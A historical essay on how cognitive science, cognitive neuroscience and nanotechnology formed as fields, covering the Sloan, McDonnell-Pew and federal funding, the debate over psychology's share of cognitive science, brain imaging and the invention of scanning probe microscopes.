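In the first half of the twentieth century, most experimental psychologists in the United States were behaviourists, who studied only what people and animals do because nobody can observe another person's thoughts. In the 1940s, engineers gave them a more respectable way to talk about what happens inside the head. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories measured information in bits. Picking one of N equally likely messages takes log₂ N bits, so picking one of eight takes three bits, whatever the messages mean.

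The Harvard psychologist George Miller used this measure to explain why listeners understand some messages through noise better than others. In 1956 he reported that immediate memory holds only about seven items, although people can remember more by grouping them. Abrahamsen and Bechtel, in *History and core themes*, give the example of 149217761860, which has too many digits to remember until someone reads them as the dates 1492, 1776 and 1860.

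In *The cognitive revolution*, Miller (2003) recalls becoming frustrated with Shannon's theory because it explained little about the mental processes involved, but psychologists kept the word "information". *What was/is “Cognitive Science” (CS)?* points out that information had no content in Shannon's theory, but did for Miller's Harvard colleague Jerome Bruner. The word belonged to a pidgin, since engineers and psychologists could both use it without agreeing on what it meant.

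Psychologists had less success with linguistics. Noam Chomsky proposed that a grammar contains rules, called transformations, that turn an underlying structure into the sentence people hear. Psychologists inferred that the more transformations a sentence needs, the harder it should be to understand. Miller found in 1962 that sentences with more transformations were harder to process and remember, but later experiments gave mixed results. Chomsky wanted to describe what speakers know about their language, and he did not think it was a linguist's job to explain how they use that knowledge from moment to moment.

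The closest exchange was between psychology and artificial intelligence (AI). Roger Schank, who had held a joint appointment in linguistics and computer science at Stanford, moved to Yale in 1974 and began working with the psychologist Robert Abelson. They wrote outlines of familiar events, which they called scripts. The restaurant script listed the roles (diner and server), the scenes (entering, ordering, eating and leaving) and the usual actions in each scene. A program using this script could read that a man ordered fish and later left, and infer that he had eaten it. AI researchers used scripts as data structures that let a program answer questions about a story, while psychologists treated them as a hypothesis about human memory and designed experiments to test it.

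Computer simulation was therefore a tool that some of the fields shared, but an anthropologist studying kinship terms or a philosopher writing about the nature of belief could work without it. In the journal's first volume, computer scientists wrote eight of the fifteen articles, psychologists wrote six, and one had authors from both fields. Most of the articles concerned computational models.

### What the Sloan Foundation paid for

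According to Miller, the name for this work didn't really matter until 1976, when the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation became interested. The foundation had just finished a successful programme in neuroscience and wanted to connect the study of the brain with the study of the mind.

Kenneth Klivington, a member of the foundation's staff, was considering a recommendation to invest in AI. Miller lobbied, "shamelessly" by his own account, for something broader. He argued that the money for an AI programme would be spent on computers, and that AI was only part of a larger movement involving at least six disciplines. He regarded psychology, linguistics and computer science as central, and neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy as peripheral. The foundation was receptive, partly because critics had accused it of becoming part of the endowment of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Encyclopedias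 still repeat the list of six disciplines, which came partly from this argument over funding.

The committee that prepared the foundation's 1978 report met once, in Kansas City. Its members knew their own fields and had heard of two or three interesting findings in the others. After hours of discussion they were unwilling to judge any field but their own, so each member summarized their own and the three editors patched the summaries together. Cognitive science had no common standards of judgement at that point.

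The report's only figure is a hexagon with a discipline at each corner. The editors drew eleven of the fifteen possible lines between disciplines, one for each pair that already had a well-defined area of joint work, such as psycholinguistics. The figure shows two-way trades and has no place for research that needs three disciplines at once. *Stabilizing cognition*, a study of the report, finds that the report alternates between convergence and multiplicity, and argues that the study of cognition could not have taken institutional form in any other way.

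The Sloan Foundation accepted the report and gave grants to several universities, on condition that they use the money to promote communication between disciplines. Interdisciplinary centres opened, and seminars and symposia flourished for several years. The grant to the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) led to a 1979 conference in La Jolla, which became the first annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society. The proceedings of the third meeting also acknowledge a Sloan grant (Cognitive Science Society, 1981). One of the smaller grants enabled Michael Gazzaniga to start what became cognitive neuroscience. Miller regretted that the foundation did not follow up on the programme.

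The Sloan Foundation's money seems to have gone mainly to centres and meetings rather than to careers that combined fields. Some centres may have used part of it to employ young researchers, but the foundation's condition for funding concerned communication. A psychologist who attended a Sloan seminar on linguistics would normally have gone back to a psychology department, where other psychologists decided on promotions. The foundation's later fellowships in computational biology, by contrast, paid each fellow to spend two years in another field's laboratory.

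The programme may have helped the society, whose first meeting it supported. It is less likely to explain the journal, which appeared a year before the report. Donald Norman, who helped found both the journal and the society, also helped start the department at UCSD, but such departments remained rare. Rigoli, Goel and colleagues (2020) note in *Where is Cognitive Science Now?* that only four departments of cognitive science granted doctorates when Núñez and colleagues did their study.

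### One science or several

Núñez and colleagues start from the premise that the founders meant cognitive science, in the singular, to have a cohesive subject matter and integrated theories. By that standard it has plainly failed. The psychologist Dedre Gentner doubted the premise and asked two of the founders about it. *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic* (Gentner, 2019) prints their replies. Norman wrote that he had "most definitely" never expected a single coherent view of cognition, and that physics and biology have no such view of their subjects either. Allan Collins wrote that he had not thought about the matter. He and his colleagues had noticed that researchers in AI, psychology and computational linguistics were addressing related issues, and had wanted a journal for the theoretical interactions between these fields.

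These people were recalling events forty years later, just after receiving an article that called their field a failure. In 1980 Collins wrote in the journal that its breadth should serve "the emergence of a substantive science of cognition". That sounds more like a single science than his later account does, though a single science can have more than one theory. Miller preferred the term "the cognitive sciences", but admitted in 2003 that he still could not resist the original dream of a unified science. The founders evidently had different aims, and some may have changed theirs over time.

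Gentner's better argument is that an agreed theory would have done harm. The early models applied rules to symbols. In the 1980s a group at UCSD revived artificial neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland published a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs, regular and irregular, without any explicit rule. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied that speakers apply a rule to regular verbs and remember the irregular ones separately. As evidence, they cited small children's mistakes such as "falled", which they explained as the result of having just worked out the rule and applying it too widely.

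Much of the fierce argument about networks took place in the society's journal and at its meetings. Gentner argues that the field would have missed this debate if it had made symbols and rules a condition of membership. The debate is also slight evidence that cognitive science is a discipline, since both camps thought the same readers were worth persuading.

Núñez and colleagues took their idea of a mature science from Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who held that a successful research programme has a "hard core" of assumptions that its members do not question. Goldstone (2019), in *Becoming cognitive science*, concedes that cognitive science may have no such core, but thinks it has succeeded in other ways, for example by inspiring deep connections between pairs of distant fields. Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, objects that Lakatos and his contemporaries drew their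 model of science mostly from physics, which is not typical. Psychology, for example, is still considered a discipline even though cognitive psychologists disagree about whether people forget mainly because memories decay or because other memories interfere with them, a question almost as old as experimental psychology.

The first claim is therefore true, but it is a weak objection. In her defence of the field, Gentner compares cognitive scientists to speakers of six languages who have gathered to solve a problem. The languages are unlikely to merge, so each speaker tries to learn one or two of the others. This is close to what Collins, Evans and Gorman called a fractionated trading zone, in which groups cooperate but stay distinct. Such a zone can be very productive, but accepting Gentner's defence means accepting that cognitive science has no creole in which to train newcomers from the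 start.

### How much of the field is psychology

Nobody in the dispute denies that psychologists are the largest group in cognitive science. Núñez and colleagues checked the author affiliations for all 1,020 articles that the journal *Cognitive Science* had published since 2000, and found that most contributors worked in psychology. They also found that cognitive psychology increasingly dominated the citations between *Cognitive Science* and other journals.

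It is harder to say how large psychology's share is and whether it is still growing. Gentner counted the authors in two issues from each decade and found that psychologists' share rose from about a quarter in 1978 to over half in 2008. She gloomily predicted that they would have the journal to themselves by 2038. But if 1978 was like 1977, two issues held only seven or eight articles. In the full 1977 volume, psychologists wrote six of the fifteen articles, or 40%. From that starting point, the rise looks much smaller.

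Richard Cooper, whose figures Gentner also reports, counted the disciplines that authors named when submitting papers to the journal. Between 2002–2006 and 2015–2019, the share of submissions naming psychology fell from 78.0% to 70.7%, while linguistics rose from 21.3% to 25.2%. AI and computer science fell from 25.3% to 11.6%. The three figures for the earlier period add up to about 125%, so many authors must have named more than one discipline.

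*Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science* (Abburu and Mukherjee, 2024) classified authors by department from 2012 to 2022. It found that 57% of first authors in two journals, *Cognitive Science* and *Cognition*, were from psychology departments, as were 50% of those in the proceedings of the society's conference.

| Measure | Years | Psychology's share |
|---|---|---|
| Articles in the first volume of *Cognitive Science*, by authors' department | 1977 | 40%, plus one joint article |
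| Authors in two issues of *Cognitive Science* | 1978 | about 25% |
| Authors in two issues of *Cognitive Science* | 2008 | over 50% |
| Submissions to *Cognitive Science* that named psychology | 2002–2006 | 78.0% |
| Submissions to *Cognitive Science* that named psychology | 2015–2019 | 70.7% |
| First authors in *Cognitive Science* and *Cognition*, by department | 2012–2022 | 57% |
| First authors in the conference proceedings, by department | 2012–2022 | 50% |

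The table combines figures produced by different methods, so psychology need not have risen from a quarter of the field to 78% and then fallen back to about half. Submissions include papers that the journal rejected, and an author who works in a school of education can still name psychology as their field. Abburu and Mukherjee also counted conservatively, leaving a "Department of Psychological and Brain Sciences" out of the psychology total. (They date Cooper's first period to 2002–2008 rather than 2002–2006.) Only Cooper's two figures come from one method applied to a large number of papers in two periods, and they show psychology declining slightly from a very high level.

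Unlike the others, Abburu and Mukherjee applied the same count to a psychology journal. In *Psychological Science*, 59% of first authors came from psychology departments, hardly more than in the two cognitive science journals. They conclude that cognitive science is largely psychology. But if two fifths of the first authors in a leading psychology journal work outside departments counted as psychology, an author's department is a poor guide to an article's discipline.

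They also compared topics and found that eight of the ten most frequent keywords were the same in the cognitive science and psychology journals, among them attention, memory and decision making. The other two were "computational modelling" and "language acquisition" in the cognitive science journals, and "motivation" and "learning" in the psychology journals. But the top ten made up only about 6% of all keywords in the cognitive science journals, so the overlap might be different further down the list.

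Citations are some help here because they show what authors had read, wherever they worked. Leydesdorff and Goldstone (2012), in *Interdisciplinarity at the Journal and Specialty Level*, analysed the references in 904 documents that *Cognitive Science* published from 1980 to 2011. They used factor analysis to find groups of journals that the same articles tend to cite. A journal's loading, between −1 and 1, measures how closely it is associated with a group. *Cognitive Science* had negative loadings on experimental psychology and formal linguistics in the late 1980s, but positive loadings on four of the five groups in the late 1990s. By 2005–2008 its highest loading was on cognitive psychology, and Leydesdorff and Goldstone describe the 2000s as a period of reintegration into that field.

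That loading was only 0.21. Squaring a loading gives the share of a journal's variation that the group accounts for, here about 4%, so "reintegration" is a strong word for it. A simpler comparison supports the claim better. The journals that *Cognitive Science* cited most in 2011 were mainly psychology journals. Only *Science*, which covers every field, was also among those that the journal *Artificial Intelligence* cited most. Robert Goldstone, a former editor of *Cognitive Science*, defended the field in 2019 but still warned of its "looming absorption" into psychology.

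Christian Schunn's more technical objection to the citation analysis by Núñez and colleagues concerns its use of hierarchical clustering, which tends to make a field that draws on several disciplines look like a branch of whichever is slightly closer. The method joins the two most similar journals, then the next most similar pair or group, until all the journals are in one tree. Suppose a cognitive science journal has a similarity of 0.40 to a psychology journal and 0.38 to a linguistics journal, while those two have a similarity of only 0.05 to each other. The method first joins cognitive science to psychology. Under one common rule, the pair's similarity to linguistics is then the average of 0.38 and 0.05, or about 0.22. The finished tree groups the cognitive science journal with psychology and places linguistics some way off, although the cognitive science journal was almost equally similar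 to both.

Schunn also notices that the main cognitive science journals formed an increasingly tight group in the trees for 2000, 2007 and 2014, and moved further from the traditional journals of cognitive psychology. If he is right, part of the evidence for absorption is evidence against it. He does not dispute that psychologists have the most influence, but points out that their numbers affect every measure, because people cite work from the field they trained in.

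In *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science* (2019), the anthropologist Andrea Bender looked for the missing disciplines in *Topics in Cognitive Science*, which the society launched in 2009. Bender found that 55 of the 442 contributions to the journal's themed collections, or 12%, dealt with anthropology or culture or used anthropological methods. Thirteen of the 42 collections included some anthropology. But the journal's editors actively recruit unusual work, as Bender says, so the result shows what they can assemble when they try. The collection with the most contributions was also a debate about anthropology's role in cognitive science, which is weak evidence that anthropology is part of the field.

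Bender is more persuasive on why the usual measures miss anthropologists. She works in a department of psychosocial science, so a count by affiliation would misclassify her. She presents one article in *Cognitive Science* as a model of interdisciplinary work involving anthropology. More than half of the 51 works it cited were anthropological, but only two had appeared in anthropology journals. Psychologists also outnumber anthropologists by ten or a hundred to one. This imbalance bears on Galison's guess that a trade among three or more groups is harder for any one of them to absorb. Cognitive science nominally had six parent disciplines, yet one of them supplied most of the authors. The relative size of the groups may matter more than how many there are.

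Judging cognitive science by psychology's standards could make it a branch of psychology, though the number of psychologists in the field would not do so alone. Gentner asks reviewers for the journal and the conference to stop insisting that every paper include an experiment on human participants, and to accept a good simulation or an analysis of a body of texts on its own. Her request suggests that some reviewers were judging cognitive science by the rules of experimental psychology, though she gives no count of how often they insist on experiments. Max Coltheart would probably mind this less, since he argued in a 2023 special issue of the Rivista Internazionale di Filosofia e Psicologia on the future of the field that psychology is central to cognitive science and should be.

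Psychology had also changed by then. *A Bibliometric Analysis of the Cognitive Turn in Psychology* (Engelen, Verhaegh and colleagues, 2023) traced which authors psychologists cited together in 332,498 articles from 1946 to 1990, and found a major shift between about 1955 and 1975. By the late 1970s cognitive research had largely displaced behaviourism. A young psychologist who wanted to study mental representations in 1980 could therefore do so without leaving psychology, which removed one of the best reasons for having a separate discipline. Leydesdorff and Goldstone see the change in psychology as a kind of success, since psychology took up much of what the journal had set out to promote.

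AI researchers left for a different reason. Most of them wanted programs that worked, whether or not people think the same way, so they did not have the same stake in the common aim described in the Sloan report, which was to discover how the mind represents and computes, and how the brain makes this possible. Between 1986 and 1988 AI journals began to form their own group, and AI became a recognisable specialty with its own departments, courses and conferences. Gentner remarks that much of AI has since moved into companies, where researchers can do their jobs without asking what cognition is.

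Language models might bring some computer scientists back to cognitive science, since engineers train these models with backpropagation, the learning method that the UCSD group introduced to cognitive scientists in 1986. Publication counts show no sign of a return so far. Computer scientists supplied only about a tenth of the publications that Abburu and Mukherjee examined, but their data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

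### What students learn

Núñez and colleagues based their other two indicators on teaching rather than publications. They looked up the backgrounds of the faculty in the four departments that granted doctorates, and found too many psychologists for an even balance, no anthropologists, and large differences in how well the other disciplines were represented. Schunn describes Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute as stronger in psychology, Johns Hopkins in linguistics and Central European University in neuroscience.

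They then compared the requirements of all 33 North American institutions that offered a bachelor's degree in cognitive science in 2018. No course title appeared in every programme's requirements, and there was no department in which every programme required a course. No programme clearly required anthropology. Many of the required courses belonged to other departments, most often psychology.

Looking for a course that all 33 programmes require is a demanding test, because one exception is enough to fail it. If 32 had required an introduction to cognitive science, there would still have been no course common to all. The test can also miss shared content, because courses with different titles may cover the same material. A better measure would be how much material a typical pair of programmes has in common. Even so, 33 psychology degrees would probably all require some psychology, whereas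 there was no single department in which all of these programmes required a course.

Schunn replies that cognitive psychology might also fail a test of shared foundations, and that physics and chemistry have had far longer to settle theirs. The comparison with psychology helps him less than it seems to, because a discipline can teach an unresolved argument as part of its core. Psychologists disagree about why people forget, but their students can learn the same experiments and the same two explanations. The programmes that Núñez and colleagues examined, however, differed even on which subjects a student should study.

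He also argues that the variety is sensible. No department can cover six disciplines well, so each specialises in what it can do best and competes for students on that basis. If every department depended heavily on neuroscience, a cut in neuroscience funding would hurt them all. This strategy may be good for the departments, but it does less for their graduates, since employers cannot tell from the name of the degree whether a graduate can run an experiment, analyse a sentence or write a program.

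People in the field considered the problem early. *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science* reports on a 1993 workshop for the US National Science Foundation that assessed the prospects of the undergraduate major and surveyed 15 programmes. Yet 25 years later the programmes still had no required course in common. Bioinformatics had a similar mixture of parent disciplines, but bioinformaticians could consult the directors of core facilities when they drew up their list of competencies. Cognitive science had no comparable group of employers. Its doctoral graduates have so few cognitive science departments to apply to that they often have to convince a department of psychology, linguistics or computer science that they meet its standards.

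## Cognitive neuroscience and the effect of brain imaging

Cognitive neuroscience is the study of how the brain produces perception, memory, language and other mental abilities. It overlaps with cognitive science in both people and subject. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *About CNS*, the name came up in a New York taxi in the late 1970s, when George Miller and the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga were going to dinner with colleagues who wanted to study how the brain enables the mind. But cognitive neuroscientists acquired an expensive instrument that several kinds of specialist needed and grants that paid people to train outside their own field, both of which cognitive scientists lacked.

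The name "cognitive neuroscience" alone did little to bring neuroscientists and psychologists together. In 1986 Joseph LeDoux and William Hirst published a book in which researchers from each field reviewed the same topics and then commented on each other's reviews. Bruer's *Can We Talk?* (2009) compared the book's two reviews of research on attention. The psychologist's review cited 93 authors and the neuroscientists' review cited 135, but only four authors appeared in both.

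### What a brain scan measures

When brain cells become more active, more blood flows to them. Positron emission tomography (PET), which researchers began using to study brain function around 1980, follows that blood with a radioactive tracer. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) instead detects changes in the blood's oxygen level, because haemoglobin has different magnetic properties with and without oxygen. *Behind the scenes of functional brain imaging* (Raichle, 1998) explains that the oxygen level changes because blood flow to an active area changes more than the area's oxygen consumption does. According to *Mapping dynamics in neuronal activation and molecular connectivity with functional PET*, fMRI opened brain imaging to many more researchers because it needs no tracer, involves no radiation and costs less.

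Both methods measure blood, so a scan reveals something about the mind only if the person in the scanner is doing a well-chosen task. Suppose a psychologist wants to know where the brain works out what a word means. She might show volunteers real words for half a minute, then meaningless strings of letters for half a minute, and repeat. For each small volume of the brain, the analysis fits an equation such as

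y(t) = b·x(t) + c + e(t)

Here y(t) is the signal from that volume at time t, x(t) is the pattern expected if the volume responded to meaning, c is a constant baseline and e(t) is noise. The psychologist's task determines x, after a correction for the few seconds the blood takes to respond. The physicist's scanner supplies y. The statistician must describe e well enough to judge whether b, the size of the response, is larger than chance would explain.

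A mistake in any of the three parts can ruin the experiment. If the words are longer than the letter strings, even a perfect scanner will map the effect of length along with the effect of meaning. The signal is also small. In a 1992 study that *Functional MRI in Radiology* credits with the first convincing results of this kind, flashing lights changed the signal from the visual cortex by only about 2%. If a scan covers 50,000 volumes and the statistician accepts any result that chance would produce 5% of the time, about 2,500 volumes will seem to respond even if none do. Dividing the 5% threshold by 50,000 removes nearly all these false alarms but also hides many real responses.

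The scanner is therefore a shared instrument in a stronger sense than computer simulation was in cognitive science. The psychologists and neuroscientists who used it also had a common stake in one hypothesis. In 1988 the psychologist Michael Posner, the neuroscientist Steven Petersen and their colleagues proposed that the brain "localizes mental operations of the kind posited by cognitive theories". Testing this required brain data from neuroscientists and a theory of the operations from psychologists.

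Some psychologists did not care where in the brain mental processes happen. Petrovich and Viola (2022), in *The “cognitive neuroscience revolution” is not a (Kuhnian) revolution*, report that sceptics liked to quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who granted that the mind is somewhere in the head but asked why it mattered exactly where.

### What McDonnell and Pew paid for

In 1989 two private charities, the James S. McDonnell Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, put up $12 million for the first three years of a programme in cognitive neuroscience. They aimed to start a new discipline, as Pennisi reported in *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience*. More than a dozen universities competed for six planned grants of $1.2 million each, and the foundations chose eight centres. The Los Angeles Times' *La Jolla Institutions to Create Brain Research Center* lists Arizona, Dartmouth,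 Johns Hopkins, the Montreal Neurological Institute, Oregon, Oxford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a group of three institutions in La Jolla, California. The La Jolla grant supported eight graduate students and four postdoctoral fellows.

The programme also made grants to individuals, mainly for postdoctoral work that other funders were unlikely to support. Dupont's *New Funding For Cognitive Neuroscience* described the terms in 1990. Research grants paid $30,000 a year for two years, and the programme preferred projects that needed at least two subfields. Separate one-year grants let scientists take postdoctoral training in a field they had not studied before.

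The McDonnell-Pew Program in Cognitive Neuroscience had awarded $23 million by the time it issued its call for proposals, *Investigator-Initiated Grants 1995-1996*. The call excluded both psychology that ignored brain mechanisms and neuroscience that had no bearing on psychological function. It favoured junior scientists who wanted to work in the laboratory of a senior scientist from a different field. It also excluded workshops and conferences, whereas much of the Sloan Foundation's money for cognitive science had gone to meetings.

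Few of these grants seem to have been for imaging. Of the 17 that the programme made in 1995, two have fMRI in their titles and one has PET. The others include studies of movement in macaque monkeys, a gene that affects the asymmetry of the brain, and disorders of spelling. So the foundations were not just paying for time in scanners, and we can consider the effects of the training money separately from those of the scanners.

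The separation is incomplete because McDonnell money also supported early PET work. The foundation gave Washington University in St. Louis $5.5 million in 1980 for a centre on higher brain function, according to WashU's *Empowering a community*. In *Imaging the mind* (1998), Marcus Raichle, who worked with Posner and Petersen in the university's PET group, thanks that centre for many years of support. He also sat on the McDonnell-Pew programme's advisory board.

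### Which came first

It is tempting to say that fMRI created the field, but the dates do not allow it.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1988 | Gazzaniga's summer institute begins; the St. Louis group publishes PET studies of attention and reading |
| 1989 | The *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* begins; in December the foundations announce their centres |
| 1990 | Seiji Ogawa observes the blood-oxygen signal in rodents |
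| 1991 | Researchers obtain the first functional MRI results in people |
| 1994 | Six scientists found the Cognitive Neuroscience Society |
| 1999 | Dartmouth has its own imaging centre for cognitive neuroscience |

The summer institute, which its students call Brain Camp, brought together about 70 young researchers for lectures, group exercises and a lot of socialising. Gazzaniga moved it to Dartmouth in its second year. Dartmouth's *What They Built at Brain Camp* (2012) quotes him as saying he wanted the students "to participate in the making of the field as well". Gazzaniga was also the first editor of the journal, which was 31 years old when the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *The Next Phase of Publishing in Cognitive Neuroscience* (2020) appeared. The society's founding date comes from Medical Xpress, which lists Gazzaniga among the six founders.

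The field had no textbook in the early 1980s. By 1997 it had a standard reference work, *The Cognitive Neurosciences*, at least according to the summer institute's grant application (reproduced on Grantome, a database of research grants). Gazzaniga directed the institute and edited the book. Every fifth year the institute invited 25 former students back for a three-week review of the field, and the results went into the book.

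fMRI came too late to explain the summer institute, the journal or the foundations' centres. The McDonnell-Pew programme cannot explain the first two either, since it announced its centres only at the end of the year in which the journal began. Both were in place before the society. PET came before all of them, so an instrument may still have helped to make the field, even if it was not the one that made it famous.

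Bruer's study is the best evidence for PET's effect. He took the 28 authors whom the two 1986 reviews of attention cited most and counted how often later papers cited each pair of them together. He then linked the authors, starting with the pair most often cited together. In the 1985 network, psychologists and neuroscientists formed separate groups with weak links between them. By 1990, before fMRI could have had much effect, a mixed group had formed around Posner and Petersen. Papers cited those two together 10 times in 1988, 56 times in 1990 and 336 times in 2000.

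Petersen had been studying attention at the National Eye Institute, in a laboratory that recorded from single brain cells in monkeys. In 1985 he moved to St. Louis to work with Posner in the PET group. This was effectively a hybrid position, though it was not called that, and it came four years before the McDonnell-Pew programme. The two specialists seem to have come together because of the PET scanner, without a scheme designed to bring them together.

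Across all 28 authors, joint citations of a psychologist and a neuroscientist rose about elevenfold between 1985 and 2005, while joint citations of any kind rose only 2.6-fold. A single pair, Posner and Petersen, accounted for about a quarter of the psychologist–neuroscientist joint citations in 2005 (10.1% of all joint citations, compared with 40% for all such pairs), so the increase is weaker evidence that the two fields were merging than it first appears. They were also the only such pair among the 28 to have written a paper together. Bruer followed authors who were already prominent in the mid-1980s, so his networks leave out the students whom the foundations paid to train.

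He also worked for the McDonnell Foundation, which had an interest in the field's success, but his results suggest that imaging shaped the field more than the foundation's training grants did. By 2000 his mixed group included researchers who study brain injuries and others who record electrical activity from the scalp, but most of those who record from single cells in monkeys still formed a separate group. The foundations had paid for both monkey and human research, yet the field formed mainly around human volunteers. Twenty-eight authors are too few to settle whether imaging mattered more than the grants.

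fMRI added scale. The 1997 summer institute was devoted to imaging and included a visit to an fMRI facility and debates on topics such as how much magnet strength matters. Yet Dartmouth, which describes itself as the first college with an imaging centre dedicated to cognitive neuroscience, dates that centre to 1999, ten years after the McDonnell-Pew award.

Gazzaniga's influence is hard to separate from that of the three conditions. He helped name the field, directed its summer institute, edited its journal and its reference book, and co-founded its society. When he left Dartmouth for the University of California, Davis, the McDonnell Foundation gave him $480,000 to support a centre there, according to the James S. McDonnell Foundation's *Renewal for McDonnell-Pew Program in Cognitive Neuroscience Center*. He had earlier received one of the Sloan Foundation's smaller grants for cognitive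 science. His energy and the loyalty of his funders may explain some of what we might otherwise attribute to the instrument or the training grants.

### Between psychology and neuroscience

Cognitive neuroscience has had its own journal and society for over thirty years. In 2014 Ochsner called it a dominant way of studying human cognition, perhaps the dominant one, in *Epilogue*, the closing chapter of a two-volume handbook of the field. But the society's members come mainly from the biological and psychological sciences, and the field's institutions have often been based in departments of other fields. The 1997 federal grant for the summer institute went to Dartmouth's psychology department. Of the eight members of the McDonnell-Pew advisory board in 1995, three worked in psychology departments and none in a cognitive neuroscience department.

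Training in cognitive neuroscience often happens in programmes that draw on existing departments. Terrence Sejnowski, who directed the La Jolla centre, later led a federally funded programme at the University of California, San Diego, that ran from 1999 to 2022. It supported four doctoral students and four postdoctoral fellows at a time, according to NIH's *Training Program in Cognitive Neuroscience*. A similar programme at Northwestern University, with 23 faculty members, received $449,701 in 2024, according to NIH's *Training Program in the Neuroscience of Human Cognition*. Public money thus took over work that private foundations had started, which did not happen with the Sloan programme. But these training programmes do not grant degrees in cognitive neuroscience, and their graduates still mostly need a psychology or neuroscience department to hire them.

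The field looks more independent in how it judges research. Its members took some time to agree on what kind of research they were doing. A philosopher who attended the society's 1996 and 1997 meetings recalls in *What The Cognitive Neurosciences Mean To Me* that people there were still asking. By 2004 they evidently had firm enough views to turn others away. Lieberman (2024), in *Social cognitive and affective neuroscience*, remembers a meeting that year about starting a journal for research on the brain and social behaviour. Most people there objected that it would cut them off from cognitive neuroscience and social psychology. He thought they were cut off already, because cognitive neuroscience journals were often uninterested in their questions and social psychology journals distrusted their methods. He became the new journal's first editor. If cognitive neuroscience's referees had merely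 applied the standards of psychology or of neuroscience, his group would not have had this trouble fitting into either field.

Petrovich and Viola's figures show that cognitive neuroscience remains closely tied to both parent disciplines. The share of neuroscience journals' references that went to experimental psychology journals roughly tripled over about forty years. The number of authors who published in both psychology and neuroscience rose from 3,648 in 1980 to 65,956 in 2020. Both fields grew enormously in that time, but the overlap grew faster. It rose from 13% to 17% of psychology's authors and, on the same figures, from 9% to 16% of neuroscience's. These findings count against the view, held by some philosophers, that the rise of cognitive neuroscience is a revolution that is replacing the older cognitive psychology. Petrovich and Viola argue that in such a revolution, neuroscientists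 would have stopped citing psychologists and few people would publish in both fields.

In Petrovich and Viola's data, experimental psychology journals and neuroscience journals each cite the other very roughly a million times. Those citations make up about 17% of the references in experimental psychology journals but only about 2% of those in neuroscience journals. Petrovich and Viola suggest that the greater prestige of biomedical science may be part of the reason for this gap. Size probably matters more, since the neuroscience journals contain about 44 million references and the experimental psychology journals about 5.8 million.

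These figures are good evidence against a revolution, but they don't show whether cognitive neuroscience is a discipline. An author who publishes in both fields may identify professionally as a cognitive neuroscientist, or may be a psychologist who occasionally uses a scanner. Petrovich and Viola suspect that researchers routinely move between psychology and neuroscience departments, though they present this only as an intuition. If they are right, cognitive neuroscientists need their own departments less than bioinformaticians do, because they can make a career in either parent discipline.

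## Nanotechnology and the national programmes that paid for it

Nanotechnology is the study and control of matter at sizes between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The field has had shared instruments since the 1980s. US government funding through the National Nanotechnology Initiative has totalled nearly $47 billion since 2001, about two thousand times what the McDonnell-Pew programme had awarded in cognitive neuroscience by the mid-1990s. Yet many of the scientists it funded still think of themselves as physicists, chemists or engineers.

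### Microscopes without lenses

An ordinary microscope cannot show atoms because a wave of visible light is more than a thousand times longer than an atom is wide. The scanning tunnelling microscope, which Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer built at IBM's Zurich laboratory in 1981, uses no light. It holds a sharp metal tip within about a nanometre of the sample, with a small voltage between the two. Some electrons cross the gap even though nothing connects the two sides, a quantum effect that physicists call tunnelling. The current I that they carry depends very steeply on the width of the gap, d. For a typical metal it falls roughly tenfold for each extra tenth of a nanometre:

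I ≈ I₀ · 10^(−d / 0.1 nm)

A bump 0.01 nanometres high therefore raises the current by about a quarter. The same steepness makes the tip effectively sharper than anyone could grind it, because an atom 0.2 nanometres behind the foremost one carries only about a hundredth as much current, so nearly all the electrons pass through a single atom. As the tip sweeps across the sample line by line, a feedback circuit raises and lowers the tip to keep the current steady, and a computer turns those movements into a map of the surface.

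The scanning tunnelling microscope works only if the sample conducts electricity, which rules out most biological material and the oxide layer on a silicon chip. Binnig told the American Physical Society that he had looked for a way around this problem for years before he saw one in the pattern of a ceiling while lying on a couch. He developed the atomic force microscope with Calvin Quate of Stanford University and Christoph Gerber of IBM. Its tip sits on the end of a tiny flexible strip called a cantilever. Forces between the atoms of the tip and the sample bend the cantilever, and current models measure the bending by reflecting a laser beam off its back. Atomic force microscopes usually cannot show single atoms, but they work on insulators, in air and under water.

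Physicists could use these instruments to find out how atoms are arranged on a silicon surface. Electrochemists could examine a metal surface in a liquid, and biologists could study molecules without putting them in a vacuum. Chip makers hoped to inspect a silicon wafer without breaking it, which electron microscopy required.

### How builders and users traded

*Instruments of Commerce and Knowledge* (Mody, 2009) reconstructs how the microscopes spread, using interviews with over 150 people who built or used them. In 1978 IBM asked Binnig and Rohrer to study thin films for a new supercomputer, but it cancelled the supercomputer before they had a working microscope. They hid the project from their managers for a while and encouraged colleagues at universities to build copies, so they could cite outside interest as a reason to continue.

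At first the best-equipped builders worked at IBM and its rival, Bell Labs. They were mostly interested in metals and semiconductors, and a group had to show single atoms of silicon before the others took its microscope seriously. The community thus had its own standard early on, although it came from one specialty, surface physics. The standard also favoured the companies, whose staff knew how to prepare silicon and could afford the vacuum chambers that keep it clean.

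Quate at Stanford and Paul Hansma at the University of California, Santa Barbara, avoided this competition by building cheaper microscopes that worked in air or liquid. They then needed something to look at, and their students tried houseplant leaves, bone from rib-eye steaks, and the electrochemistry of Coke and Pepsi. Biologists and chemists were unlikely to trust pictures from people who did not know how to prepare a sample, so both groups took in young researchers from those fields. The visitors showed the students how to handle samples and learned to use the microscope in return.

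These visits were the closest the probe microscopists came to having hybrid positions. Unlike the Sloan fellows in computational biology, however, a visiting biologist was supposed to return to biology and win other biologists over to the microscope. Some visitors took a microscope with them or used their new skill to get tenure in their own discipline. The visits gave the microscope new users but produced few people whose careers depended on a new field.

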